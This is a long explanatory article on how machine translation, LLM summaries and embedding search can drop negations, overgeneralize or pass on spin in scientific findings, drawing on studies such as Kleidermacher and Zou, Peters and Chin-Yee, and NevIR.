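A score of 95.9% means about two wrong answers per paper, but not all of them are translation errors. The model scored 97.3% on the English originals, missing eight of 300 questions. At least one of the eight had no correct option. The choices for the percentage of patients who lost their dissociative symptoms (feelings of detachment) after treatment ranged from 15% to 55%, but according to the article, treatment relieved these symptoms in all the patients who had them.

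The translations scored only 1.4 points lower than the originals, or about two extra wrong answers for every three papers. This gap may have little to do with the translated articles, because the translations' average rose to 97.2%, almost the same as the originals', when Kleidermacher and Zou left the questions in English.

These results are good evidence that machine translation preserves most details, but much weaker evidence about reversals, because each question is worth only two points. A translation could score 98% and still be wrong about whether the treatment worked.

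A reversed finding might not lower the score by even those two points. Suppose the translation of a drug trial drops the "not" from "did not reduce mortality". Questions about the dose, the number of patients or the length of the trial would still have the same answers. The error would show up only in a question about whether the drug reduced mortality, and only if the reversed result was one of the options. Kleidermacher and Zou asked the model for "detailed and specific questions" covering the article's results, figures and tables, which doesn't guarantee a question of this kind.

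A question can also reveal information that the translation has lost. In one published example, the question is why an experimental setup "is described as dimension and basis independent". If the translated article had said "dependent", the question would have supplied the correct word, and the model could still have chosen the right explanation, that the researchers could adjust the size and shape of the beam.

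Repetition within a paper can also hide a reversal. Authors usually state their main finding in the abstract, the results and the conclusion, and often in a table. If the translation drops a negation in one of these places, a model that reads the whole article can still get the answer from another. Repetition also protects people who read the whole paper, but not those who read only an abstract with the negation missing.

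Kleidermacher and Zou didn't insert reversed sentences into translations to see whether the scores fell. However, they compared three models on another 24 articles, translated into ten languages, and checked each translation for missing equations, tables and formulas:

| Model | Average quiz score | Translations with a missing element (of 240) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.5% | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 94.7% | 53 |
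| Qwen 2.5 | 86.6% | 168 |

Llama 3.3 lost an equation, table or formula in 22% of its translations, but its average score was less than a point below GPT-4o's. If losing tables barely lowers the quiz score, losing a "not" is unlikely to lower it much either. Newer models have replaced all three models, so these results are more useful for judging the quiz than for choosing a model.

The same model scored much lower in a 2025 study by ByteDance Seed and Peking University, which Slashdot also summarized. The study ranked 20 LLMs on translation between Chinese and English. Human experts scored 80 and GPT-5-high nearly 77, while GPT-4o and most of the others scored below 60. The two scales aren't comparable, but the ranking suggests that a model can score 96% on the quiz and still make many mistakes.

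Kleidermacher and Zou's own sample translations include a distorted claim. An English article on the diet of cats gives "the median adult body mass" of the species they eat as 45.45 g. The Spanish version calls this figure the *masa corporal media*, the mean body mass, and leaves out "adult". The Chinese version keeps both details. The difference matters because a few very heavy species can raise the mean far above the median. But every number in the Spanish passage is correct, and a reader asked for the figure for birds or mammals would still give the right answer.

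### What authors noticed in their own papers

Kleidermacher and Zou also gave each of 15 researchers a native-language translation of one of their own papers. Fourteen reported few or no issues with how it conveyed the original information. Thirteen thought other speakers of their language would understand the key ideas with few or no issues.

Most of the complaints were about style and vocabulary. The model translated "edge coupling", a term from optics, into French as *couplage par bord*, where specialists say *couplage par la tranche*. An energy "gap" became *brecha* ("breach") in Spanish, although many physicists would use the English word. Five of the 15 authors objected to such "overtranslation", where the model translates terms that researchers normally leave in English. Two noticed that the model had translated the same term inconsistently, probably because it worked on a few paragraphs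 at a time.

Kleidermacher and Zou then gave the model an example translation that kept some English terms and showed the new results to five authors who had complained. Three preferred the version with English terms, and two the full translation. One suggested putting the English term in brackets after the translated one, which would also help readers check an unfamiliar word.

The paper describes no complaints about reversed claims. This is mildly reassuring, but 15 papers is a small sample, and "few or no issues" could still include a reversed sentence. Authors also know what they found, so they may overlook a missing "not" that would mislead someone else.

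General ratings of translations are unreliable. In *Fluent but not fail-safe* (Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists assessed the same 30 German radiology reports, which DeepL had translated into English. They barely agreed on how good each translation was, with an agreement score of 0.08 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Yet their corrected versions were very similar. Asking authors to correct their translated papers would probably have revealed more than asking for their overall impressions.

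Another limitation is that Kleidermacher and Zou translated from English, while arXiv's rule requires translation into English. The smaller models that Nguyen and colleagues tested preserved polarity slightly less often when translating into English.

### Why research text is hard to translate

Specialist terms often resemble other words or have a different meaning in everyday language. Seibold and colleagues' full study covered 310 radiology reports. The radiologists rated 65% of the translations good or excellent, but they also found some serious errors. In one report, *Mehrsklerosierung*, which means increased hardening, usually of bone, became "multiple sclerosis", a disease of the nervous system. In another, a joint between two bones of a finger or toe became the joint at the base of a toe.

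The errors in those examples change the diagnosis or the anatomy, but confusing a technical meaning with an everyday one can also reverse a claim. A "positive" biopsy is one that found disease, so a translator who takes "positive" to mean "good" tells the patient the opposite. The error is less obvious with "significant", which is *signifikant* in German in the statistical sense and *bedeutend* in the everyday sense of "important". If "no significant difference" becomes *kein bedeutender Unterschied*, a null result turns into a claim that any difference is too small to matter.

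Formulas are easier to translate than the words around them, because software can copy formulas unchanged, as ChinaXiv Translations says it does. But a theorem may depend on words like "unless", "at most" or "sufficient", and translating "at most" as "at least" reverses an inequality even if every symbol is correct. Mathematicians therefore have a practical reason to worry about arXiv's rule, apart from the status of their languages.

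English readers can misread numbers that the software leaves unchanged. A German table may write 1,200 as 1.200 and 0.03 as 0,03, and an English reader may take 1.200 for slightly more than one.

Tables also depend on short notes that explain how to read them. For example, in the Cochrane review *Physical rehabilitation approaches for the recovery of function and mobility following stroke*, Todhunter-Brown, Sellers and colleagues (2025) state that a higher number is better for independence in daily activities, while a lower one is better for length of hospital stay. If a translation swapped "higher" and "lower" in one of these notes, it would reverse the meaning of every result the note applies to, although all the numbers would still be correct.

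Cautious writing adds further risks. A trial report might say, "These data are not sufficient to exclude the possibility that the drug increased mortality in some patients." Dropping "not" reverses the claim, while dropping "in some patients" only makes it too broad. An evaluator who marks whole sentences as right or wrong would count both errors equally.

### Translated trials in systematic reviews

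A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question and often combines their results. Leaving out studies in other languages can bias the answer, but professional translation is expensive, so reviewers have long been tempted to use free software.

Balk, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Data extraction from machine-translated versus original language randomized trial reports*, tested whether researchers can safely extract data from machine-translated papers. They used Google Translate to translate ten trials in each of five languages into English. Two researchers who didn't know the original language then extracted data from each translation, such as the trial's design, treatments, outcomes and results. Balk and colleagues compared these data with what two fluent readers had extracted from the original. They adjusted the comparison for how accurately each researcher extracted data from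 ten trials published in English.

| Original language | Items extracted correctly more than half the time | Items extracted correctly more than 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 93% | 30% |
| German | 89% | 22% |
| Japanese | 89% | 19% |
| French | 85% | 26% |
| Chinese | 78% | 41% |

Chinese is last in one column and first in the other because accuracy varied so much between items. Researchers working from Chinese trials got some items right almost every time and others wrong more than half the time.

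Across languages, the researchers were most accurate on the trial's design and least accurate on its results, including the size of the difference between the groups. Errors in the results are the most serious kind if the concern is reversed findings. However, Balk and colleagues counted wrong, incomplete and overlooked data together as disagreements, so we can't tell from their figures how many findings were reversed. The researchers were also working on random topics outside their expertise, which probably made them less accurate than a real review team.

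The accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest, because Google Translate didn't yet use neural networks in 2013. The findings about readers have dated less. Researchers' confidence in a translation was almost unrelated to how accurately they had extracted the data. Across all languages, accuracy was between 76% and 79% at every level of confidence. For Chinese trials it was 88% when they had little confidence and 73% when they had more. French was the exception, with 94% accuracy at high confidence and 67% otherwise. Balk and colleagues suggested that readers couldn't tell a poor translation from a poorly reported trial. Modern translations are more fluent, so readers now have even fewer clues that a translation is poor.

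Balk and colleagues concluded that reviewers could reasonably include or exclude machine-translated trials. They recommended that reviewers who include these trials repeat the analysis without them to see whether the conclusion changes. If it does, the cause might be a translation error or a real difference between the trials, and someone would need to read the originals to find out which.

It is hard to tell how often reviewers use machine translation today, because many don't report how they handled other languages. Scotti, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, examined 2,271 reviews published between 2017 and 2024 by Cochrane and two other sources with high standards. Only 93 (about 4%) reported using electronic translation tools, and 482 (about 21%) reported using human translators. The approach to translation was unclear for about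 64%, so the 4% is a minimum. PRISMA, the most widely used reporting standard for reviews, does call for a description of how articles were translated.

Research plans suggest that the rate of machine translation is higher than 4%. *Language inclusion intentions in scoping reviews* (2025) looked at plans for scoping reviews, which map the existing research on a topic. Of 97 plans that explained how the team would read papers in other languages, 30 included machine translation and 11 included professional translators. Most plans relied at least partly on languages the team already knew.

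Checks on the translations vary. *Digital Psychological Wellbeing Interventions for Family Carers of Children and Adults* (2025) used Google Translate to extract data from a Spanish paper. It acknowledges that the translation couldn't be validated and that "some minor inaccuracies are possible". Without a check, the authors couldn't know that any inaccuracies were minor.

Todhunter-Brown and colleagues did check. Half of the 267 studies in their stroke review took place in China, and the team used Google Translate to extract data from papers in Chinese. They rechecked a random 10% of these data and found no serious errors, while acknowledging the limits of this approach. It is the most encouraging evidence from a real review, but a clean result from a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a team translates 100 papers, rechecks ten and finds nothing wrong. If p is the share of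 papers with a serious error, the chance of this happening is roughly

(1 − p)¹⁰

which is still 5% when p is 26%. The check makes it unlikely that most of the papers contain serious errors, but it can't show that errors are rare.

### The missing count of reversals

None of these studies of translated research papers counts reversed claims separately. The closest thing to a count is an additional analysis in Seibold and colleagues' work on radiology reports, which sorted the errors of several translation systems into categories, including "negation/uncertainty". Errors in this category did occur, but less often than errors in abbreviations, terminology, anatomy or diagnosis. However, the category combines a lost "no" with a lost "possibly", and radiology reports are shorter and more formulaic than research papers.

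A proper count of inverted claims would require bilingual readers to compare each main claim in a paper with its translation and mark it as preserved, distorted or inverted. If one claim in 1,000 were inverted, they would have to check about 3,000 claims for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 20 main claims per paper, that would take 150 papers, ten times as many as authors read in Kleidermacher and Zou's study.

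## How summaries change what a study found

Summarizing a text means leaving out most of it, which would be an error in a translation. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, collected 35,626 short summaries that researchers had written of papers they cited. The summaries averaged 25 words, compared with 192 for the abstracts. A summary that short has little room for both a finding and the words that limit or negate it.

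### One null result and its possible summaries

Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, reprint the abstract of a trial in advanced breast cancer. It compared two drugs, here called "treatment A" and "comparator B", in 400 women whose cancer had progressed despite earlier hormone treatment. The main outcome was the time until the cancer progressed again. The investigators reported:

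- a hazard ratio for progression of 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14 and a p-value of 0.43
- a median time to progression of 5.4 months with treatment A and 3.4 months with comparator B
- tumour responses in 17.5% of patients on either drug
- a median response lasting 19.0 months with treatment A and 10.8 months with comparator B, among patients who responded

The hazard ratio is the rate of progression with treatment A divided by the rate with comparator B. A value of 0.92 means an 8% lower rate with treatment A, but the interval runs from a 26% lower rate to a 14% higher one. Treatment A could be clearly better than comparator B, about the same or somewhat worse.

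If a summary of this abstract keeps the two medians but omits the hazard ratio, readers learn that the cancer took two months longer to progress with treatment A, but not that chance could easily explain the difference.

Cutting qualifiers from a finding can change which question it answers. For example, a summary might shorten "Treatment A was not more effective than comparator B" to "Treatment A was not effective." But comparator B was also a cancer drug, so the trial did not test whether treatment A works better than no treatment.

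Merging results hides their differences. The investigators wrote that the efficacy results slightly favoured treatment A, but those results were an inconclusive result for progression, an exact tie in response rates and a statistically significant advantage in the duration of response.

Finally, the summarizer has to put the numbers into words. "Similar", "no better" and "slightly better" are all natural ways to describe a hazard ratio of 0.92, but they leave out the confidence interval, which shows the range of effects the trial could not rule out.

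| Possible summary | How it compares with the result |
|---|---|
| The trial could not establish whether A delays progression more than B. | Accurate |
| A and B are equally effective. | Turns a null result into proof of no difference |
| A has no effect on advanced breast cancer. | Answers a question the trial did not ask |
| A may delay progression more than B. | Fits the data, but so does the opposite |
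| A delays progression more than B. | Turns a null result into a positive finding |

"May delay progression" is the hardest of these to judge. The sentence is true because the data are consistent with a benefit. But they are also consistent with a disadvantage, and a summary that mentions only the benefit leaves readers more hopeful than the trial justifies. Anyone who shortens the sentence further need only delete "may" to produce the inverted claim in the last row.

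### Contradicted and unsupported statements

Evaluators usually compare a summary with its source in terms of *entailment*. One text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. For a source S and a statement c in the summary, there are three possibilities:

- supported: S entails c
- contradicted: S entails not-c
- unsupported: S entails neither c nor not-c

In *PERCS*, Salvi, Chawla and colleagues (2025) had two physicians check 2,000 GPT-4 summaries of biomedical abstracts. Their list of errors separates contradictions from jumping to conclusions and hallucinations. A summary contradicts the abstract if it reports no effect when the abstract reports that a drug reduced symptoms. Changing "may help" to "proven cure" counts as jumping to conclusions, and mentioning an unrelated drug counts as a hallucination.

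A single error rate that combines these types mostly measures additions. According to the annotation guide in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), written for patient summaries of hospital notes, most errors are unsupported facts, such as a medication that the notes never mention. An unsupported statement can also be true. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) note that human writers often add correct background information, which counts as an error in a strict comparison with the source. On a set of accessible summaries of scientific papers, human writers scored below the average of five LLMs in that comparison, but their scores recovered when Liu and colleagues checked the claims against outside sources.

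Null results fit this scheme badly. A non-significant difference doesn't show whether two treatments work equally well, so a strict annotator would label "A and B are equally effective" as unsupported, the same label as for an invented dosage. Counting only contradictions would miss this error, which is one of the most common ways to misreport a trial.

*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) shows how the categories apply to summaries of clinical trials. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarized the registry records of 200 trials for three audiences: healthcare providers, patients, and payers such as insurers. This produced 1,800 summaries. The instructions prohibited adding information that was not in the record. One annotator scored a sample of 51 summaries on six dimensions, from 1 (clear violation) to 3 (full faithfulness).

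Unsupported claims were the worst problem, with a mean score of 1.55. Factual accuracy, which covers effect sizes and other numerical results, averaged 2.29. Selective reporting averaged 2.71 and the handling of statistical claims 2.73. There was only one annotator, so it is unknown how far another reader would have agreed. The registry record also gives limited detail, so a statement that the published trial report supports could still have lost points. A reversed result and a wrong percentage would both have lowered the accuracy score, so that score alone can't show how often results were reversed.

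Williams did measure contradiction separately, using a small model that estimates whether the record contradicts each sentence (a later section covers such automatic checks). Supplying the LLMs with related abstracts raised the share of supported sentences by 1.3 percentage points, or about one sentence in 77. For GPT-4o, the improvement came mainly from fewer contradictions. The gain is statistically reliable across 1,800 summaries, but few readers would notice it.

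The clearest separate count by human experts concerns long answers to questions about papers, a task close to summarizing. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) examined answers about whether microbes cause cancer. It separated hallucinations and distortions from omissions and from additions that the paper supported:

| Model | Hallucinations or distortions | Supported additions | Omissions |
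|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 51 | 68 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 62 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 62 | 64 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 7 | 62 | 66 |

Each model answered 75 questions. The two larger models made no errors of the first kind, which is good evidence that they seldom misread a paper when asked a precise question about it. But with only 75 answers from each, their true rate of such errors could still be a few percent.

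According to the journal version of the study, most of the smaller models' errors were misreadings of the text, not inventions. In two cases, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano did not mark a criterion for causing cancer as fulfilled, although all the experts had. That is closer to an opposite answer than to a missing detail, yet GPT-5's count of distortions is zero. Even a study that classifies errors carefully may not have a category for reversals.

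Individual examples show that models turn null results into favourable ones. *Summarizing clinical evidence utilizing large language models for cancer treatments* describes a study in which reviewers read summaries of myeloma treatments without knowing which model had written them. A LLaMA model wrote that one drug combination had shown "similar efficacy but improved tolerability" in the ENDURANCE trial. The trial had not shown that the combination was more effective or better tolerated.

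### Overgeneralization in 4,900 summaries

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured how broad the claims in research summaries are. The study tested ten LLMs on 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. The models produced 4,300 summaries of abstracts and 600 of articles.

Peters and Chin-Yee classed a text as *generalized* if its statement of results did at least one of the following:

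- described a whole category without a quantifier such as "some" or "75%", as in "parental warmth is protective"
- reported the result in the present tense, as a standing fact, instead of in the past tense
- recommended an action, such as prescribing a treatment

They classed all other texts as *restricted*. To check the coding, a researcher reclassified 100 of the texts without knowing where they came from. Agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.79 and 0.95 out of 1.

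Authors generalize too, and 54% of the 200 original abstracts already contained a generalized conclusion. Among the 100 medical abstracts, only 20% did, which left the models more room to broaden the claims. The table gives each model's increase over that 20%, in percentage points. The second column of figures is for a prompt with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
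|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | −1 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |

For DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, the increase ranged from 26 to 73 points, depending on the prompt. None of the Claude models' summaries differed significantly from the original abstracts, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 20-point increase was close to significance.

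Of the six models that received both prompts, all but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse when asked for accuracy. Overall, the request roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who can't stop thinking of an elephant after being told not to, but they didn't test that explanation. Asking models to work step by step made no significant difference overall. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, and at a temperature of 0 the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7.

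Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to overgeneralize more, which is true within the LLaMA and Claude families. But with the simple request, DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4.5, both tested in 2025, added fewer generalized conclusions than the older GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2. The researchers used some models through their public websites, where they couldn't control the temperature, so differences between models may partly reflect settings.

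For the 100 full articles, they compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which experts write for doctors. The human summaries were not statistically significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the LLM summaries as in the human ones (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

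Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. When the event is common, odds grow much faster than the chance itself, so an odds ratio of 4.85 does not mean "nearly five times as likely", the wording Peters and Chin-Yee use. The paper also describes LLaMA 3.3's summaries of abstracts as 39 times more likely to generalize, but with the simple request the share rose from 20% to 89%, or about four and a half times.

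News coverage then combined separate results from the study. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries, versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify. The comparison with experts used only the 600 article summaries and included no Llama model.

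These figures measure how broad the summaries' claims are, so they can't be read as rates of reversal. One original abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of obesity-related cancer, and DeepSeek changed this to "is associated". That counts as an overgeneralization, but the direction of the finding is unchanged. The coding would also miss a reversal written in the past tense. If a trial found that a drug did not reduce deaths, the summary "The drug reduced deaths among the patients studied" would count as restricted.

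Some of the examples come close to the null-result errors described above. One abstract stated that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. GPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which keeps the negation but turns an inconclusive comparison in one trial into a general claim about coffee. Another trial found that a procedure for blocked leg arteries was safe and technically feasible. DeepSeek called it a "safe and effective treatment option", so a finding about whether surgeons could do the procedure became a claim that it works.

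All ten models are now old, and there seems to be no published repeat of the test on models released in 2026, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current models. A retest could still use the same coding method and add a column for claims whose direction changed.

### How people and models read unqualified claims

Linguists use the term *generics* for statements that describe a category without saying how many of its members are meant, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events." In a follow-up study, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested how differently people understand generics. They showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. They also gave ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 the same survey 50 times each.

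Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated, on five-point scales, how broadly it applied and how credible it was. The table gives the differences from laypeople's ratings of generics:

| Group | How broadly it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
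| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A scientist may therefore write a generic for colleagues who will read it narrowly, and a lay reader will take it more broadly than the scientist intended. The laypeople in this survey had at most a bachelor's degree, and many had studied a science, so the gap could be wider for the general public. Participants overall judged past-tense statements to be narrower than generics and very slightly more credible, so writers don't seem to lose credibility by reporting what a study found instead of generalizing.

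The participants also chose which wording best described a statistically significant result of medium size. Among the humans, 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and 6% chose the bare "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare version in 52% of runs. DeepSeek was closer to the humans, choosing "this study suggests" in 56% of runs.

Peters and colleagues treat a model's ratings as stable patterns in its output. The ratings are not evidence that the model holds beliefs about statins, but the patterns may help explain why generics are so common in LLM summaries. To establish that, researchers would have to show that models with higher ratings also write more generics, and the survey didn't include any summarizing.

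### When the abstract is already favourable

Authors often present null results favourably, a practice called *spin*, before any model processes them. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found spin in 25 of 71 trials. The most common form was optimistic language, such as "encouraging" or "trend toward improvement" for non-significant results. Reports of five trials claimed that treatments were equivalent without adequate support. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) cites manual audits of abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis. The audits found spin in 47% to 71% of these abstracts, depending on the field.

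The breast cancer abstract, for example, concludes that treatment A was "at least as effective" as comparator B. But the confidence interval allows for a 14% higher rate of progression with treatment A, and the abstract gives no equivalence margin to show that this difference would be small enough to ignore.

Yun and colleagues tested whether spin influences LLMs. They used 30 cancer trial abstracts with null results and spin, each paired with a version that earlier researchers had rewritten to remove the spin. Twenty-two models read both versions and rated, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. The models' ratings averaged 3.38 points higher for the version with spin. When experts did the same task in the earlier study, their ratings of the two versions differed by only 0.71 points.

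The models then rewrote the abstracts in plain language at a ten-year-old's reading level, and three LLMs rated the rewritten versions. Treatments still scored higher when the original abstract contained spin, by 2.47, 3.59 or 4.32 points depending on which LLM did the rating. The favourable framing therefore carried over into the plain-language versions. Yun and colleagues couldn't establish whether the models had made it stronger, and no lay readers took part.

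The size of these differences should be interpreted cautiously, because the rewritten abstracts change the content as well as making the wording more neutral. The breast cancer version adds the death rates and leaves out some favourable secondary results, so a careful reader might reasonably rate the two versions differently. It also concludes flatly that treatment A "was not more effective", which is closer to a claim of no difference than the interval justifies. A model that rated this version low may have been repeating that overstatement, which is a different mistake about the same null result.

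Many of the models could recognize spin when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% of the abstracts correctly, but the average for all 22 models was 67%, where guessing would give 50%. Asking a model to look for spin before rating the treatment cut the average difference from 3.38 to 1.14 points. This instruction helped less on a second set of 150 abstracts from other fields of medicine, for which GPT-4o had written the versions without spin.

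These models are old too, and a well-designed prompt can make spin easier to recognize. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, an LLM reached 95.8% accuracy in repeated tests on 60 already classified abstracts. It then found possible or probable spin in 44.6% of 663 psychiatric abstracts. Software could run such a check before summarizing a paper and warn readers when the abstract may be more positive than the results.

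Ordinary faithfulness scores don't detect this error, because a summary that repeats "at least as effective" is faithful to the abstract. Finding the error requires comparing the conclusion with the numbers, and a tool that reads only abstracts may not have all of them.

### Do models summarize better than people?

There is a serious case that LLMs summarize as well as people do. Liu and colleagues set out the evidence for this view, though they disagree with it. In a 2023 study by Pu and colleagues, people preferred LLM summaries to human-written ones, and the researchers concluded that conventional summarization research was no longer necessary. Zhang and colleagues (2024) had professional freelancers write new summaries of news stories, and evaluators judged the LLM summaries to be about as good. Other researchers found fewer unsupported statements in LLM summaries than in human ones.

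Results from specialist fields are similar. *LitSumm* combined an LLM with automated checks to summarize research on noncoding RNAs, which are RNA molecules that don't carry the instructions for a protein. Human raters judged most of a sample of 50 summaries as high or very high quality. The usual faults were in the references and in how the summaries combined information from several papers.

The most direct comparison is *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026). Ten specialists each wrote a short, referenced answer to a clinical question. Three LLMs answered the same questions using research abstracts retrieved by software. Other specialists scored all four answers to each question without knowing who had written them, taking off a point for each flaw.

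The specialists averaged 9.14 out of 10 for correctness, and Anthropic's Sonnet averaged 9.12. GPT-4o scored significantly lower, at 8.16. Evaluators preferred the specialists' answers in 26 of 50 evaluations. They identified the human answer 64% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Lozano and colleagues also scored misinterpretation of the literature separately from fabrication. Human answers lost the fewest points for misinterpretation, 0.18 on average, but Sonnet lost the fewest for fabricated content. Misinterpretation is the more relevant category for reversed findings, though it also includes milder errors. The study found no significant difference between Sonnet and the specialists, but ten questions are too few to show that they are equally reliable.

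Similar wording doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Lyu and Ke had five open-weight LLMs, which anyone can download, write very short summaries of abstracts that researchers had already summarized. Between 33% and 40% of the words in a typical LLM summary did not appear in the abstract, compared with 46% for the researchers. The LLM summaries were also harder to read than the abstracts, and most were much longer than requested. Qwen3's averaged 153 words, compared with 25 for the researchers'. Staying close to the abstract's wording should prevent some mistakes, but it also preserves any spin, and a copied sentence that has lost its "not" still matches the original almost word for word. Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, increased the overlap between summary and abstract by repeating sentences from the abstract in the prompt, even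 when they chose those sentences at random.

Liu and colleagues tested newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The texts came from five collections, which included very long documents, scientific papers and European laws. Three crowd workers ranked each set of summaries without knowing which one a human had written. They ranked the human summary above any given model's 66% to 90% of the time. When the models acted as judges, with each model's verdict on its own summary excluded, the human summaries won 70% to 95% of comparisons.

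Separate ratings for different qualities help explain why earlier studies favoured the models. On five-point scales, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence. If evaluators give only one overall score, a fluent summary can score higher despite being less faithful to the source.

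This is the strongest evidence that recent models still fall short of human writers, although it covers much more than research papers and the crowd workers were not specialists. The results also depend on who the human writers are. *NEJM Journal Watch* employs experts, while Peters and Chin-Yee expect more exaggeration from university press offices, which have reasons to make research sound exciting. The relevant comparison therefore depends on who would otherwise write the summary.

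## Searching and questioning the literature when findings are negative

A literature tool can summarize a paper only after its search has found it. Older systems look for the words of the user's question. Many newer ones also use an embedding model, which turns the question and each passage into vectors (lists of numbers), and return the passages closest to the question. A common measure of closeness between a question q and a document d is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

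cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. The tool treats this closeness as relevance.

### Why a claim and its denial lie close together

"Coffee causes heartburn" and "Coffee does not cause heartburn" have the same subject and nearly the same words. A simplified vector might represent each sentence with two numbers, the first for topic and the second for polarity. If the two sentences become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), their cosine similarity is 0.98. Real vectors don't separate topic from polarity so neatly, but when polarity makes up a small part of the vector, reversing it still hardly changes the similarity. A search for "coffee does not cause heartburn" can therefore return papers reporting that it does.

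Two features of embedding models make this likely. They process the question and the document separately, so the document's vector has to sum up the whole passage without reference to the question. Many of them also learn from MS MARCO, a large collection of real search queries and matching passages. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) notes that this collection contains very little negation. A model can do well on such data by matching topics.

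A search for "coffee causes heartburn" can return papers that found no such effect alongside papers that found one. This is harmless if the user wants to know whether coffee causes heartburn, because both kinds of paper are relevant. It causes trouble when the user, or an LLM writing the answer, assumes that the top results support the statement in the query.

### Testing search with paired documents

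NevIR tests search systems on pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, such as descriptions of a locked box and an unlocked box. Each pair comes with two questions, one for each document. The system ranks the two documents for each question and passes only if it gets both rankings right. Random guessing passes 25% of the time, but a system that ignores the negation always fails because it ranks the same document first both times.

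Van den Elsen and colleagues repeated the original test and added newer systems:

| How the system ranks documents | System | Pairs with both rankings right |
|---|---|---|
| Counts matching words | TF-IDF | 2.0% |
| Compares vectors | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 22.6% |
| Compares vectors | GritLM-7B | 39.0% |
| Reads question and document together | jina-reranker-v2 | 65.2% |
| LLM sorts the documents | GPT-4o | 70.1% |
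| LLM sorts the documents | o3-mini | 77.3% |

GritLM-7B scored highest of the embedding models, while people scored 100%. The systems in the last three rows do better because they process the question and the document together. They are too slow to run on a whole library, so tools use them to rerank a short list from a faster search.

Ranking two documents is easier than ranking a full list of results. Bian, Xu and colleagues (*Preference Is Not Position*, 2026) put the NevIR passages into a collection of about 2,000 and combined keyword search with two kinds of vector search. The combined search ranked the passages correctly for both questions in 10.8% of pairs. When the language model Qwen3-14B reranked the top 20 results, the figure rose to 59.0%. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table, because the systems ranked whole lists and the percentages cover only pairs that the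 search had found.

The correct passage and its opposite both usually ranked near the top, with average positions of 4.0 and 4.2 under the combined search. A person who reads the first ten results will normally see both and can compare them. A tool that gives an LLM only the first result would pass on the correct passage 34% of the time, or 59% after reranking.

The reranker's grades show where the remaining mistakes come from. Bian and colleagues asked it to grade each passage from 0 to 4, where 4 means the passage explicitly meets every condition in the question. In about one search in five, it gave a 4 to both the correct passage and the one that differed from it by a negation. Reranking also took about eight seconds per question on one graphics card.

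Training on negation pairs raised one small embedding model's NevIR score from 11% to 50% in a study by Van den Elsen and colleagues, but the model became worse at ordinary searches and began to favour documents about the wrong famous person. Stopping the training at a better point recovered some of the lost performance. For most types of model, the improvement did not carry over to questions that exclude something, such as which flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands. A tool that passes one negation test may therefore fail on another form of negation.

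### Keyword search is more sensitive, but to what?

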